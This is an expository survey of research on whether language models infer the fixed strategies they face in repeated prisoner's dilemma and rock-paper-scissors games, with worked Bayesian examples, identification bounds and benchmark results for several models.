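# Whether language models understand the strategies they play against in repeated games

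## Repeated games, strategies and language models as players

A repeated game is one that the same players play for many rounds, each seeing what both did in earlier rounds. Economists and biologists have long used such games to study cooperation and conflict. Since about 2023, computer scientists have also used them to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text and continue it. In a typical experiment, a model plays dozens of rounds against a simple program that follows a fixed rule. Each round gives the model more evidence about its opponent. Researchers can then examine whether the model works out the rule, how many rounds it needs, and whether its own moves depend on what it has worked out.

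The question is partly of practical interest because companies now let language models deal with other agents on people's behalf. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to models that negotiate contracts, buy supplies and settle disputes, and to emerging marketplaces with AI agents on both sides. A model that misreads the other party may give away money or start a conflict with a partner who would have kept cooperating.

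### The prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Other numbers would work, as long as the payoffs keep the same ranking from highest to lowest.

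In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet two defectors earn 1 each where two cooperators would have earned 3 each. Repetition changes these incentives because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. How much it changes them depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If both know the number of rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one. If each also expects the other to see this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, most current work avoids the problem by letting the game continue after each round with some fixed probability, so that no player knows which round is the last.

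Rock-paper-scissors is the purely competitive case. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and whatever one player wins the other loses, so there is nothing to cooperate about. A player who picks each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anybody, but also earns nothing from a predictable opponent. Profit comes from reading the other side. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 0.25 points a round on average. (A model with a mere habit of playing paper would do just as well here, so even this profit proves little unless it survives a change of opponent.)

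### Strategies and their best responses

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) gives the usual game-theory definition of a strategy, which is a rule that takes the history of both players' moves in all earlier rounds and returns a probability of cooperating in the next. The rule must cover every possible history, including those that never come up. There is one history before round 1 (the empty one), 4 before round 2 and 16 before round 3, so a strategy for even a three-round game must cover 21 histories. Counting only strategies that choose a definite move after each history, rather than a probability, there are 2²¹, or about two million.

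The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists more than two dozen named strategies and families, six of which recur in tests of language models. The table lists these six with the best response to each, which is the way of playing that earns the most against it in a long game with no known last round.

| Opponent's strategy | What it does | Best response | Points per round |
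|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Always defect | 5 |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Always defect | 1 |
| Random | Cooperates with probability one half | Always defect | 3 on average |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move | Cooperate | 3 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good | Cooperate; once the trigger has gone off, defect | 3, or 1 after the trigger |
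| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3, changes it after 1 or 0 | Nearly a tie between cooperating and always defecting | About 3 |

Always cooperate and tit-for-tat make the same moves against a player who never defects, but they call for opposite play because they respond differently to defection. Against always cooperate, a defection gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) with no later loss. Against tit-for-tat, it gains the same 2 points, but the opponent defects in the next round. A player who has returned to cooperating by then scores 0 instead of 3 in that round, while one who keeps defecting scores 1 per round from then on. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, a single defection gains 2 points and loses an expected 3δ, so cooperating is better when δ exceeds two thirds. Against grim trigger, a defection lowers the player's payoff from 3 to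 1 in every later round, so cooperating is already better when δ exceeds one half.

In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) computed best responses among the 16 deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round. Although they used different payoffs and let players make occasional mistakes, they still found that the best response is to defect against always cooperate and always defect, and to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

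With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it makes little sense to mark a model right or wrong for its long-run choice against win-stay lose-shift, because constant defection earns about as much as steady mutual cooperation. The strategy became prominent when Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported its success in evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates, earns 0 and switches to defection; then both defect, it earns 1 and switches back. The defector alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as mutual cooperation. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* gives figures for players who make a mistake once in a thousand moves: always defect earns 2.999 a round against win-stay lose-shift, which earns 2.995 against itself. The tie depends on the payoffs, and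 in the game that Kim and colleagues analysed, cooperation wins clearly when cooperating lowers a player's own payoff only a little, while defection wins clearly when cooperating lowers it a lot.

A known last round changes the table only slightly. The best response to tit-for-tat is then to cooperate until the final round and defect there. Tit-for-tat is a fixed program that does not change its play as the end approaches, so backward induction gives its opponent no reason to defect earlier. A model that cooperates in all ten rounds of a ten-round game differs from the best response in one move.

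### How a language model plays

In these experiments, a language model gets all its information about the game from its prompt, the text it receives. Each round, the experimenter's software sends the model a prompt with the payoffs and the moves so far. The software then extracts the model's move from the reply, computes the opponent's move from a fixed rule, and adds both moves to the record for the next prompt.

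*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) provides a good example of a prompt for playing repeated games. The prompt describes a repeated two-player game against a fixed opponent, with the four payoff combinations written out in words and a 70 per cent chance that the game continues after the current round. It then lists up to ten recent rounds with both players' moves. The model must think step by step about what the opponent is likely to do and what serves the model's own long-run interest, then end with a line that states its action. The prompt does not name the game or the opponent's strategy. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model with openly available weights. It played 30-round games against all the opponents in the table except win-stay lose-shift.

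Small choices in such a prompt, such as the 70 per cent figure, can matter a good deal. That figure is just above the two-thirds threshold, so cooperation is only just the right answer. A model that took the figure at face value would calculate that a single defection against tit-for-tat lowers its score by a tenth of a point (2 gained, 2.1 lost). Affonso instead tells the model that there will be ten rounds, and Singh and colleagues ran one version with a known length of 50 rounds and another with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each turn.

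Studies also differ in how they name the game and its moves. The prompt used by Singh and colleagues opens by telling the model that it is playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma, which may lead it to recall the large literature on that game. Affonso, who tested 25 models, replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral pairs of letters such as J and F, drew a new pair for each game and shuffled the order of the options. Affonso's prompts also include the full history of play, whereas a ten-round window eventually drops the early moves. Against grim trigger, the dropped moves can include the one defection that explains all of the opponent's later defections.

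Some experimenters ask for no written reasoning. One prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) requires a single line with the letter of the chosen action. It also limits the opponent to two possible types, one that plays action A with probability 0.28 and one that plays it with probability 0.63. When the model returns only a letter, experimenters have to infer its reasoning from its moves, its answers to separate questions or its internal activations.

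A model may also fail because it cannot read the record of play. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, checked for this by asking models about the rules, who did what in a given round, and the running totals. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded, mostly answered with an accuracy between 0.8 and 1.0. Llama 2 did much worse on the totals until the prompt stated them. Passing such a check shows that a model can look up the moves, which is necessary for understanding the opponent but far from sufficient.

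### Four abilities that a single move can hide

Take five rounds between a model and an unknown opponent, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C | D | C | D | C |
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | D |

Naming the strategy means recognizing that from round 2 on the opponent has copied the model's previous move, as tit-for-tat would, although five rounds cannot rule out a random player who happened to produce the same sequence. Forecasting means predicting the opponent's next move, which under tit-for-tat is C because the model played C in round 5. The best response in a long game is also C. Carrying out a rule is a separate skill. If the experimenter told the model to play tit-for-tat, it would have to play D, the opponent's last move.

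A model can have some of these abilities without the others. Another model might notice only that the opponent has alternated since round 2 and conclude that it alternates regardless of what anyone does. That model would correctly forecast C but then defect, because its moves could not affect such an opponent. Defecting would be a mistake, because the actual opponent does react to its moves. A forecast for one round is not enough to choose a move in the prisoner's dilemma, since defection gives a higher payoff within the round whatever the opponent plays. The player also needs to know how the opponent will react later, which requires knowing the opponent's strategy.

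Some recent experiments test different parts of this understanding separately. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) shows a model a series of rock-paper-scissors rounds and asks it to identify both players' strategies, give their move probabilities where applicable, and continue the game in a way that fits those strategies. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses one prompt that asks the model to label the opponent's strategy, and another that supplies a forecast and asks the model to compare the outcomes of its two options.

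In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to use this to predict its behaviour. Playing against a fixed program requires at most a limited form of this ability, since a player can work out a strategy like tit-for-tat from the moves alone, without attributing beliefs or desires to the program.

A player can score well without knowing which strategy it faces, so the score alone does not show whether it understands its opponent. According to the table above, a model that always defects gets the highest possible return against always cooperate, always defect and random, even if it ignores the history. GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 1.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's tests, would come close to this. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting scores about 1 point a round instead of 3, so a model's total depends heavily on which opponents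 the experimenter included.

Tournaments between ordinary programs had shown before language models that a program can win with or without a model of its opponent, so a win alone does not reveal which method it used. Tit-for-tat, which has no such model, won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments. A program called Adaptive Pavlov won a 2005 re-run by modeling its opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it played tit-for-tat for six rounds, used the opponent's responses to place it in one of five categories, and then played the best strategy against that category.

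In the experiment of Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, the gap appears within a single model. After reasoning in writing about the random player, the model picked the right description of that player from five options only 26 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Yet its average probability of choosing the best move was 0.87. It tended to defect when it was unsure, and defection is the best move against a random player.

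## What a history of moves can and cannot reveal

A model that cannot name its opponent's strategy has failed only if the moves so far contained enough evidence to name it. One way to check is to calculate what an ideal observer would believe after each round. This is an imaginary reasoner that sees the same moves as the model, starts with a list of candidate strategies and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, with no slips of memory or arithmetic. If the ideal observer is still undecided after round 5, a model that gives the right answer at that point has made a lucky guess, and one that gives a wrong answer may have reasoned perfectly well. (For rock-paper-scissors, *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* uses a related yardstick, a maximum-likelihood baseline.)

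### Five candidates and a run of cooperation

Suppose the opponent plays one of five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger or random. The observer starts by giving each a probability of one fifth. After every round, it multiplies each strategy's probability by the chance that the strategy would produce the move just seen, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

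Now both players cooperate for five rounds. The first round rules out always defect. A random player would cooperate five times in a row with probability 1/32, while always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would do so with certainty. The weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1/32 add up to 97/32, so always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each have a probability of 32/97, or about 0.33, and the random player has 1/97.

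Further cooperation cannot break the tie. After n rounds of it, each of the three tied strategies has probability 2ⁿ/(3·2ⁿ + 1), which approaches one third but never reaches it. Strategies are observationally equivalent on a record of play if they give the same probability to every move the opponent made, and these three are equivalent on any record in which the other player never defects. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023) reports that Lebiere and Anderson discussed the same problem in 2011 for rock-paper-scissors, where many models of an opponent correspond to the same behaviour.

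The observer gets down to three serious candidates only because it started with five. One play of a three-round game passes through just three of the 21 histories that a strategy must cover. The other 18 moves stay open, so 2¹⁸ (262,144) deterministic strategies fit the record equally well. Longer games have the same problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a family of grim triggers that each have a built-in date from which they defect without provocation. However long cooperation has lasted, it cannot rule out those with later dates. Choosing from five labels is therefore a much easier problem for a model than answering an open question. For a fair comparison, the ideal observer needs the same list as the model.

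### Breaking the tie with a defection

The player has to defect and watch the reply to tell always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger apart. Suppose the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, and the player defects in round 6 and cooperates in rounds 7 and 8. The table shows the observer's beliefs, which have given always defect zero probability since round 1.

| After round | Player | Opponent | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Random |
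|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | C | C | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.010 |
| 6 | D | C | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.005 |
| 7 | C | D | 0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| 8 | C | C | 0 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.004 |

The observer learns almost nothing from the opponent's move in round 6, because the players move at the same time and the opponent has not yet seen the defection. The opponent's defection in round 7 rules out always cooperate, but tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both retaliate, so they remain tied. In round 8 the opponent cooperates, as tit-for-tat would after the player's return to cooperation, whereas grim trigger would have kept defecting. The probability of tit-for-tat is now 256/257. The remaining 1/257 is the probability of a random player that happened to produce the same eight moves.

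The player's cooperation in round 7 matters as much as its defection in round 6. If it had defected in round 7 too, both remaining candidates would have defected in round 8, so that round would not have distinguished them.

The notation in *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Prentner, 2020) helps show why. It describes any strategy that looks back one round as four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of that round. With the opponent's move written first, the outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), always cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1) and grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0). While both players cooperate, the history reveals only the first number, which is 1 for all three strategies. The probe reveals the second and third. Win-stay lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1), so if it were also on the list, it would be tied with grim trigger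 after round 8. To tell those two apart, the player would have to defect in round 8 while the opponent is defecting, and see whether the opponent cooperates in round 9.

The answer came in round 8 only because the player probed late. Against tit-for-tat, a player that defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2 can assign that strategy a probability of 8/9 after three rounds and 32/33 after five. Always defect can be identified without a probe, since five defections in a row raise its probability to 32/33 whatever the player does. If the player always cooperates, a random opponent can be identified with certainty once it has both cooperated and defected, which takes three rounds on average. The earliest round at which a model can fairly be expected to know its opponent therefore depends on which opponent it faces and how the model itself has played.

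### What a probe costs

Against tit-for-tat, the probe gains 2 points in round 6 and loses 3 in round 7, so the player becomes nearly certain about the opponent at a net loss of 1 point.

Against grim trigger, the player loses many points to get the same information. It earns 5 points in round 6, 0 in round 7, and 0 again in round 8, when it cooperates once more before finding out that the opponent will not forgive. From then on it can earn at most 1 point a round instead of 3. In a 30-round game, it collects 27 points from round 6 onwards instead of 75, a loss of 48. Against always cooperate, the player gains from the probe. It earns 2 extra points in round 6, sees in round 7 that the opponent does not retaliate, and can defect from round 8 on for 2 extra points every round, a total gain of 48 over the 30-round game.

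If the number of remaining rounds is fixed at three or more, the gain from probing against always cooperate cancels the loss against grim trigger. A player who thinks the three strategies equally likely therefore loses a third of a point on average by probing, compared with cooperating throughout. This ignores the 1 per cent chance of a random opponent, which hardly changes the figure. If the game may stop after any round, probing does better, because the extra points come in round 6 and the retaliation may never arrive. The probe gains about 0.4 points on average if the chance of continuing after each round is 70 per cent, but loses about 0.2 if it is 95 per cent.

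A model that cooperates to the end and cannot identify which of the three strategies it faced may therefore be playing very well. Wyeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty for Bayesian players in general. They write that the main obstacle to proving that such players learn is that the players may believe exploration is too dangerous.

Exploration seems to work better against opponents that forgive defections. Prentner built a program that estimates the four numbers from scratch by playing at random for a while, then picks the move with the higher expected payoff over two rounds. With 20 random rounds in matches of 200, it won a tournament of ten strategies with 2.547 points a round, ahead of a generous version of tit-for-tat with 2.494. None of its nine rivals was a grim trigger, so the early random defections did no permanent damage. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration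 and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, also found that exploration can significantly improve a program that models its opponent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

### How many rounds identification takes

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum number of observations an ideal learner would need to identify a wider range of opponents. In its benchmark, a model has a limited number of turns to explore a hidden rule, such as an opponent's strategy. The most general bound is that picking out one of H candidates takes at least log₂ H / log₂ k replies, rounded up, because a reply with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information. With five candidates and two possible moves, the minimum is three rounds, which is also how long defecting and then cooperating takes to separate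 the four deterministic candidates.

Identifying an opponent's fixed cycle of P moves takes P + 1 rounds, one full cycle and one more move to confirm it. A seven-move cycle in rock-paper-scissors would take eight rounds. The extra move is weak confirmation if the observer does not know the cycle's length. Rock, paper, scissors, rock fits a three-move cycle, but it also fits a four-move cycle of those same moves, and the two first differ in the fifth round.

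Opponents that react to the other player are harder to infer from a history of moves. Many of them are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the automaton's next move, and that state and the other player's move together determine the next state. Tit-for-tat has two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The number of rounds that Yin and colleagues give for learning such an opponent grows with the number of states times the number of actions. This product is the number of transitions the observer has to learn, which is four for tit-for-tat.

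In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to identify an opponent grows faster than its number of states times the number of actions. As *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) recounts, Moore showed that a learner who can only try inputs and watch the outputs cannot settle on the right automaton in finite time. Angluin later showed that knowing the number of states makes it possible, though the number of trials may grow exponentially with that number. For example, an opponent might work like a combination lock, defecting until the other player has made one particular sequence of ten moves and then cooperating for good. Eleven states are enough for this strategy, so states times actions is only 22. But there are 1,024 possible sequences and each round completes just one of them, so an unlucky player needs more than a thousand rounds.

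Angluin's method also lets the learner restart the machine, which a player in the middle of a repeated game cannot do. According to *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013), Rivest and Schapire found a way to learn without restarts. They used homing sequences, series of inputs chosen so that the replies show which state the machine has reached. A player could use one to identify an opponent's current state, but no series of moves returns grim trigger to its cooperative state once the player has defected.

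When a strategy is random, halving the margin of error in an estimate of its cooperation rate takes four times as many rounds. Estimating a rate near one half to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 100 rounds, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes nearly 400. A typical experiment has only 30 or 50. Choosing between two known rates takes far fewer rounds. For the two opponent types in the letter-only prompt described earlier (0.28 and 0.63), about a dozen rounds are enough, on average, to reach odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the right one.

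Yin and colleagues tested 19 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best result was 93 per cent of the optimal score against a seven-move rock-paper-scissors cycle, and 35 per cent against a harder opponent in a card game. These scores measure how well the models played, so they do not show directly whether a model had identified the rule. Giving the models 20 exploration turns instead of 10 and a second attempt brought negligible improvement in the games.

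The weakness seems to lie partly in how models choose what to try. For hidden circuits and ciphers, the researchers ran a version in which three models saw no answers until they had asked all their questions. The models did about as well as when they saw each answer immediately, which suggests they made little use of earlier answers to choose the next question. It is unclear whether they probe opponents in games just as poorly, but if they ignore earlier replies there too, they will find a good probe only by luck.

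### Accurate forecasts without identification

After the five rounds of cooperation in the worked example, the observer's best guess at the opponent's strategy has a probability of only 0.33. Yet the observer assigns a probability of 0.995 to the opponent cooperating in the next round, and such forecasts will stay right as long as the player keeps cooperating.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players in an infinitely repeated game who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. They proved that the players' forecasts of future play become accurate in the long run if their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in play. Giving the true strategies any positive probability at the start is enough, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

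The observer's probability for a whole record is the average of the probabilities that the five candidate strategies assign to it. Because the true strategy is one of the five, this average is always at least one fifth of the true strategy's probability, however long the record. Each round in which the observer forecasts worse than the true strategy lowers the ratio between the two probabilities, on average. Since the ratio can't fall below one fifth, the observer must eventually stop making serious errors.

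The guarantee covers only the path that play takes, not how the opponent would respond to moves the player never makes. The best response can depend on those untested reactions. A player who cooperates for a thousand rounds with an opponent that always cooperates may forecast every move correctly and still earn 3 points a round when defecting would earn 5. Kalai and Lehrer also showed that players who all choose best responses to their beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. This result does not carry over to games against a fixed program, which follows its rule whether or not that rule is a best response.

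When an experimenter draws the opponent from a known list, an observer with that list has a "grain of truth", meaning that the opponent's actual strategy is among those the observer considers possible. This condition is harder to meet when two players are both learning, because each one's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the other and may fall outside the set that the other considers possible. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) proves that in some very simple games with incomplete information, players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately.

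Wyeth and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that avoids the problem. It includes every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs over the class itself. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that use the oracle. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle can answer at random. An ordinary computer can approximate these strategies more and more closely but cannot determine how close it has come, so they are not a practical benchmark for a 30-round experiment.

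*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* extends the 1993 result to language-model agents. Because language models choose their output partly at random, the proof assumes that the agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and plays the best response to that hypothesis rather than to its beliefs as a whole. The agent's forecasts still become accurate if its beliefs contain a grain of truth, but it may never settle on which strategy it faces.

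The proof needs further conditions for that opinion to settle on the right strategy. The agent must consider a finite set of strategies that includes the true one, and every strategy in the set must give every move at least some small fixed probability. The move probabilities under the wrong strategies must also keep differing from those under the true one along the actual path of play. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference as the average amount of evidence per round in favour of the true strategy, and it must stay above zero over the long run. If tit-for-tat and always cooperate make mistakes equally often, the divergence between them is zero in every round of mutual cooperation, so the condition fails there.

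While such a tie lasts, an agent that acts on a single strategy drawn from its beliefs may earn less than it could. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it falls short of the best response to those beliefs by at most the probability that two independent draws would disagree. That probability is 0.67 after the five cooperative rounds, too high to guarantee much, and 0.008 after the probe. During the tie, the agent will also draw "always cooperate" about a third of the time and respond by defecting, so it may start a probe by accident.

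The theorem does not cover games such as rock-paper-scissors, and it gives no limit on how many rounds it takes for the forecasts to become good. It also relies on earlier work for the premise that language models update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. It is therefore better evidence about what a Bayesian agent could achieve than about what any particular model understands in round 10.

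### When early rounds drop out of the prompt

An observer can also lose evidence. Some prompts show only the latest rounds, as in the reasoning-trace study, which uses a ten-round window. Suppose that both players go back to cooperating after the probe. Just before round 18, the window contains rounds 8 to 17, all of them mutual cooperation. An observer that sees only those rounds is back at a three-way tie and would have to probe again to break it, whereas one with the full record would have put tit-for-tat above 99 per cent since round 8. A model that answers "tit-for-tat" in round 10 and "always cooperate" in round 20 has therefore not necessarily become confused, and the ideal observer should work from the same window as the model.

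A window showing only recent rounds can make strategies look the same when the full record would distinguish them. Ten rounds of mutual defection fit always defect, tit-for-tat and a grim trigger that has already been set off. The full record would also show the opponent's opening move, which would separate always defect from the other two. With only the window, a player can test for tit-for-tat by cooperating once, giving up only one point (0 instead of 1). A tit-for-tat opponent will cooperate in the next round.

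The problem is worse when the window is shorter than the opponent's memory. According to *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024), a model with a shorter memory than the opponent's strategy cannot represent the moves that the strategy produces. For example, an opponent that copies the player's move from twelve rounds earlier follows a simple, deterministic rule. Someone who sees only the last ten rounds may find no pattern in its moves and reasonably conclude that it is playing at random.

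## Naming the strategy behind the moves

A model may fail to name the opponent's strategy even when the record of play is enough to identify it. Researchers have tested this ability in four main ways. They let the model choose from a list of strategies, ask it for the probabilities of the opponent's moves, search its written reasoning for a description, or show it the opponent's program. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, partly because the tests require different things.

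### Lists and probabilities

When the model is given a list of strategies, it only has to pick a label. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, it gets the rules, the history and a list of strategies with short descriptions, and must return exactly one of them. An ordinary program can choose from the same list, so researchers can compare the model's answers with the program's. But the list also makes the task easier, because it shows the model which patterns to look for.

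Asking for probabilities avoids giving the model a list of strategies to choose from. One prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* shows the model 27 rounds of a two-action game and asks for the opponent's most likely probability distribution over the two actions. The model doesn't need to know the name of any strategy, and an estimate that is slightly off can still score almost full marks. But a single distribution is a poor description of an opponent that reacts to the other player's moves. Against a player who defects at random half the time, tit-for-tat also defects about half the time, so an estimate of 50 per cent is accurate but doesn't show that tit-for-tat is copying the other player's previous move.

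Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model to predict only the opponent's next move, given the game so far. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) did this in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two actions, where the seeker wins by matching the hider. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew the exact probability of every move and could score the model's forecast against that probability rather than against the move actually played.

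They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts. When they told it the opponent's type and settings, its mean squared error was 0.012, or a typical miss of 0.11. When it had only the history, the error rose to 0.052, or a typical miss of 0.23. Always answering 0.5 had given an error of 0.059 in an earlier set of matches, so without the description the model was hardly better than a constant guess. Further training on examples that often left out the description cut the history-only error by about a third. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, had errors of about 0.06 from history alone in a separate set of matches.

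### Watching from outside the game

In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had the model watch a game instead of playing it, so that its own moves could not affect the result. Two programs played 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the model had to identify each one's strategy from a list of 19. Three of these strategies always play the same move, 13 mix the moves with fixed probabilities, and three react to the other player's last move. The model saw ten rounds before its first guess and never more than the latest 50. Each answer included a strategy label for each program, a confidence level and a few phrases of reasoning.

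The two labels imply probabilities that player 1 wins, draws or loses a round, which Wang and Liu compared with the true ones. In one match, player 1 chose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while player 2 always chose paper. Player 1's true probabilities were therefore 0.25 for a win, 0.25 for a draw and 0.5 for a loss. Suppose the observer recognizes player 2's strategy but mistakes player 1's for an adjacent one on the list, which plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The observer's labels then imply 0.167 for a win, 0.333 for a draw and 0.5 for a loss. The table shows how this answer would score on the three measures.

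| Measure | Calculation | Both labels correct | One label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | For each result, the true probability times the logarithm of the implied one, summed and with the sign reversed | 1.040 | 1.069 |
| Brier score | The sum of the squared differences between implied and true probabilities | 0 | 0.014 |
| Expected-value discrepancy | The squared error in player 1's average payoff (win probability minus loss probability) | 0 | 0.007 |

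Cross-entropy stays above zero even for correct labels, because round results are uncertain. It rises steeply when an observer treats a common result as nearly impossible. The expected-value discrepancy reveals errors about which player has the advantage.

Wang and Liu average the three measures into one figure, the Union Loss. They first divide the expected-value discrepancy by its maximum of 4 and rescale cross-entropy to run from 0 to 1 across all match-ups. They leave the Brier score unchanged because they assume it already lies between 0 and 1. With three possible results it can reach 2, so it may have more weight in the average than they intended.

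All of these measures compare results, and different strategies can produce the same results. Two players who always choose paper draw every round. An observer who says that both always choose rock also predicts a draw every round, so gets a perfect score despite misidentifying both strategies. Wang and Liu therefore added a strategy identification rate, the percentage of rounds in which the model named both players' strategies correctly.

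| Match | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-biased player against all-paper player | 0% | 21.5% | 57.5% |
| Paper-heavy player against an even mix of paper and scissors | 0% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Fixed-probability player against one that reacts to the last move | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In the second match, GPT-4o-mini had a low, steady Brier score but never named both players' strategies correctly. Some of its explanations contradicted themselves. For example, it described one player as preferring paper, then matched that player to the rock-biased strategy.

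OpenAI's o3 did much better than its 57.5 per cent suggests. Wang and Liu print its reasoning for ten rounds of the first match. It recognized the all-paper player in all ten. It called the other player rock-biased in six and chose one of two similar strategies in the other four. Fifty rounds are too few to separate such similar strategies reliably. An ideal observer that picked the most likely of the 19 labels from 50 rounds would name the rock-biased player correctly only about 53 per cent of the time. o3 was therefore about as accurate as the evidence allowed, though luck could have helped or hurt it considerably in a single match of 200 rounds.

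Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short of that limit, and miscounting was not always the reason. At round 120 it reported that player 1 had played 52 per cent rock, 24 per cent paper and 24 per cent scissors. These frequencies are almost exactly those of the rock-biased strategy on the list, but Claude named the uniformly random player as the closest match.

The near-zero results in the third match are harder to interpret. Wang and Liu prompted the model to compute each player's move frequencies and find the closest distribution on the list. This is sensible for the 16 strategies with fixed probabilities, but it steers the model away from the three that react. Wang and Liu also describe the fixed-probability player in this match inconsistently, as uniformly random in one place and as favouring paper in another. The match therefore provides little evidence about whether these models could have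 spotted a reactive player with better instructions.

### Longer histories, worse answers

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* reports a much larger test with the same 19 strategies. The researchers gave models complete records of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds, with 150 games at each length. In a third of the games, both players used fixed probabilities. In the rest, one player reacted to the other's previous move by copying it, playing the move that would have beaten it, or playing the move that would have lost to it. The prompt was more helpful this time, with instructions to check round by round for reactions before turning to frequencies, and to count each player's moves before answering.

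The seven configurations were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B and two modes of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek Reasoner reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek Chat does not. The researchers ran them in April and July 2026. They set GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to low reasoning effort, so the results may understate what those two models can do.

All seven configurations were worse, on average, at naming the reactive players than the fixed-probability ones. The gap was statistically significant for all but GPT-5. With 1,000 rounds of evidence instead of 100, all seven were less accurate on the fixed-probability players, and nearly all were less accurate on the reactive ones. On the fixed-probability players, GPT-5-mini dropped from 72 to 30 per cent and GPT-4.1 from 87 to 66 per cent. The table gives the percentage of reactive players that four configurations named correctly.

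| Model | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 82 | 88 | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58 | 52 | 34 | 40 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 42 | 48 | 44 | 14 |

A simple program, by contrast, named every player correctly at every length. It uses maximum likelihood, which means it calculates how probable the observed moves are under each strategy on the list and picks the strategy that makes them most probable. For a player with fixed probabilities, it adds up the log probabilities of the player's moves. For a reactive rule, it gives a high probability to each move that follows the rule and a very low one to each move that breaks it, so it takes a long series of slips to rule the strategy out.

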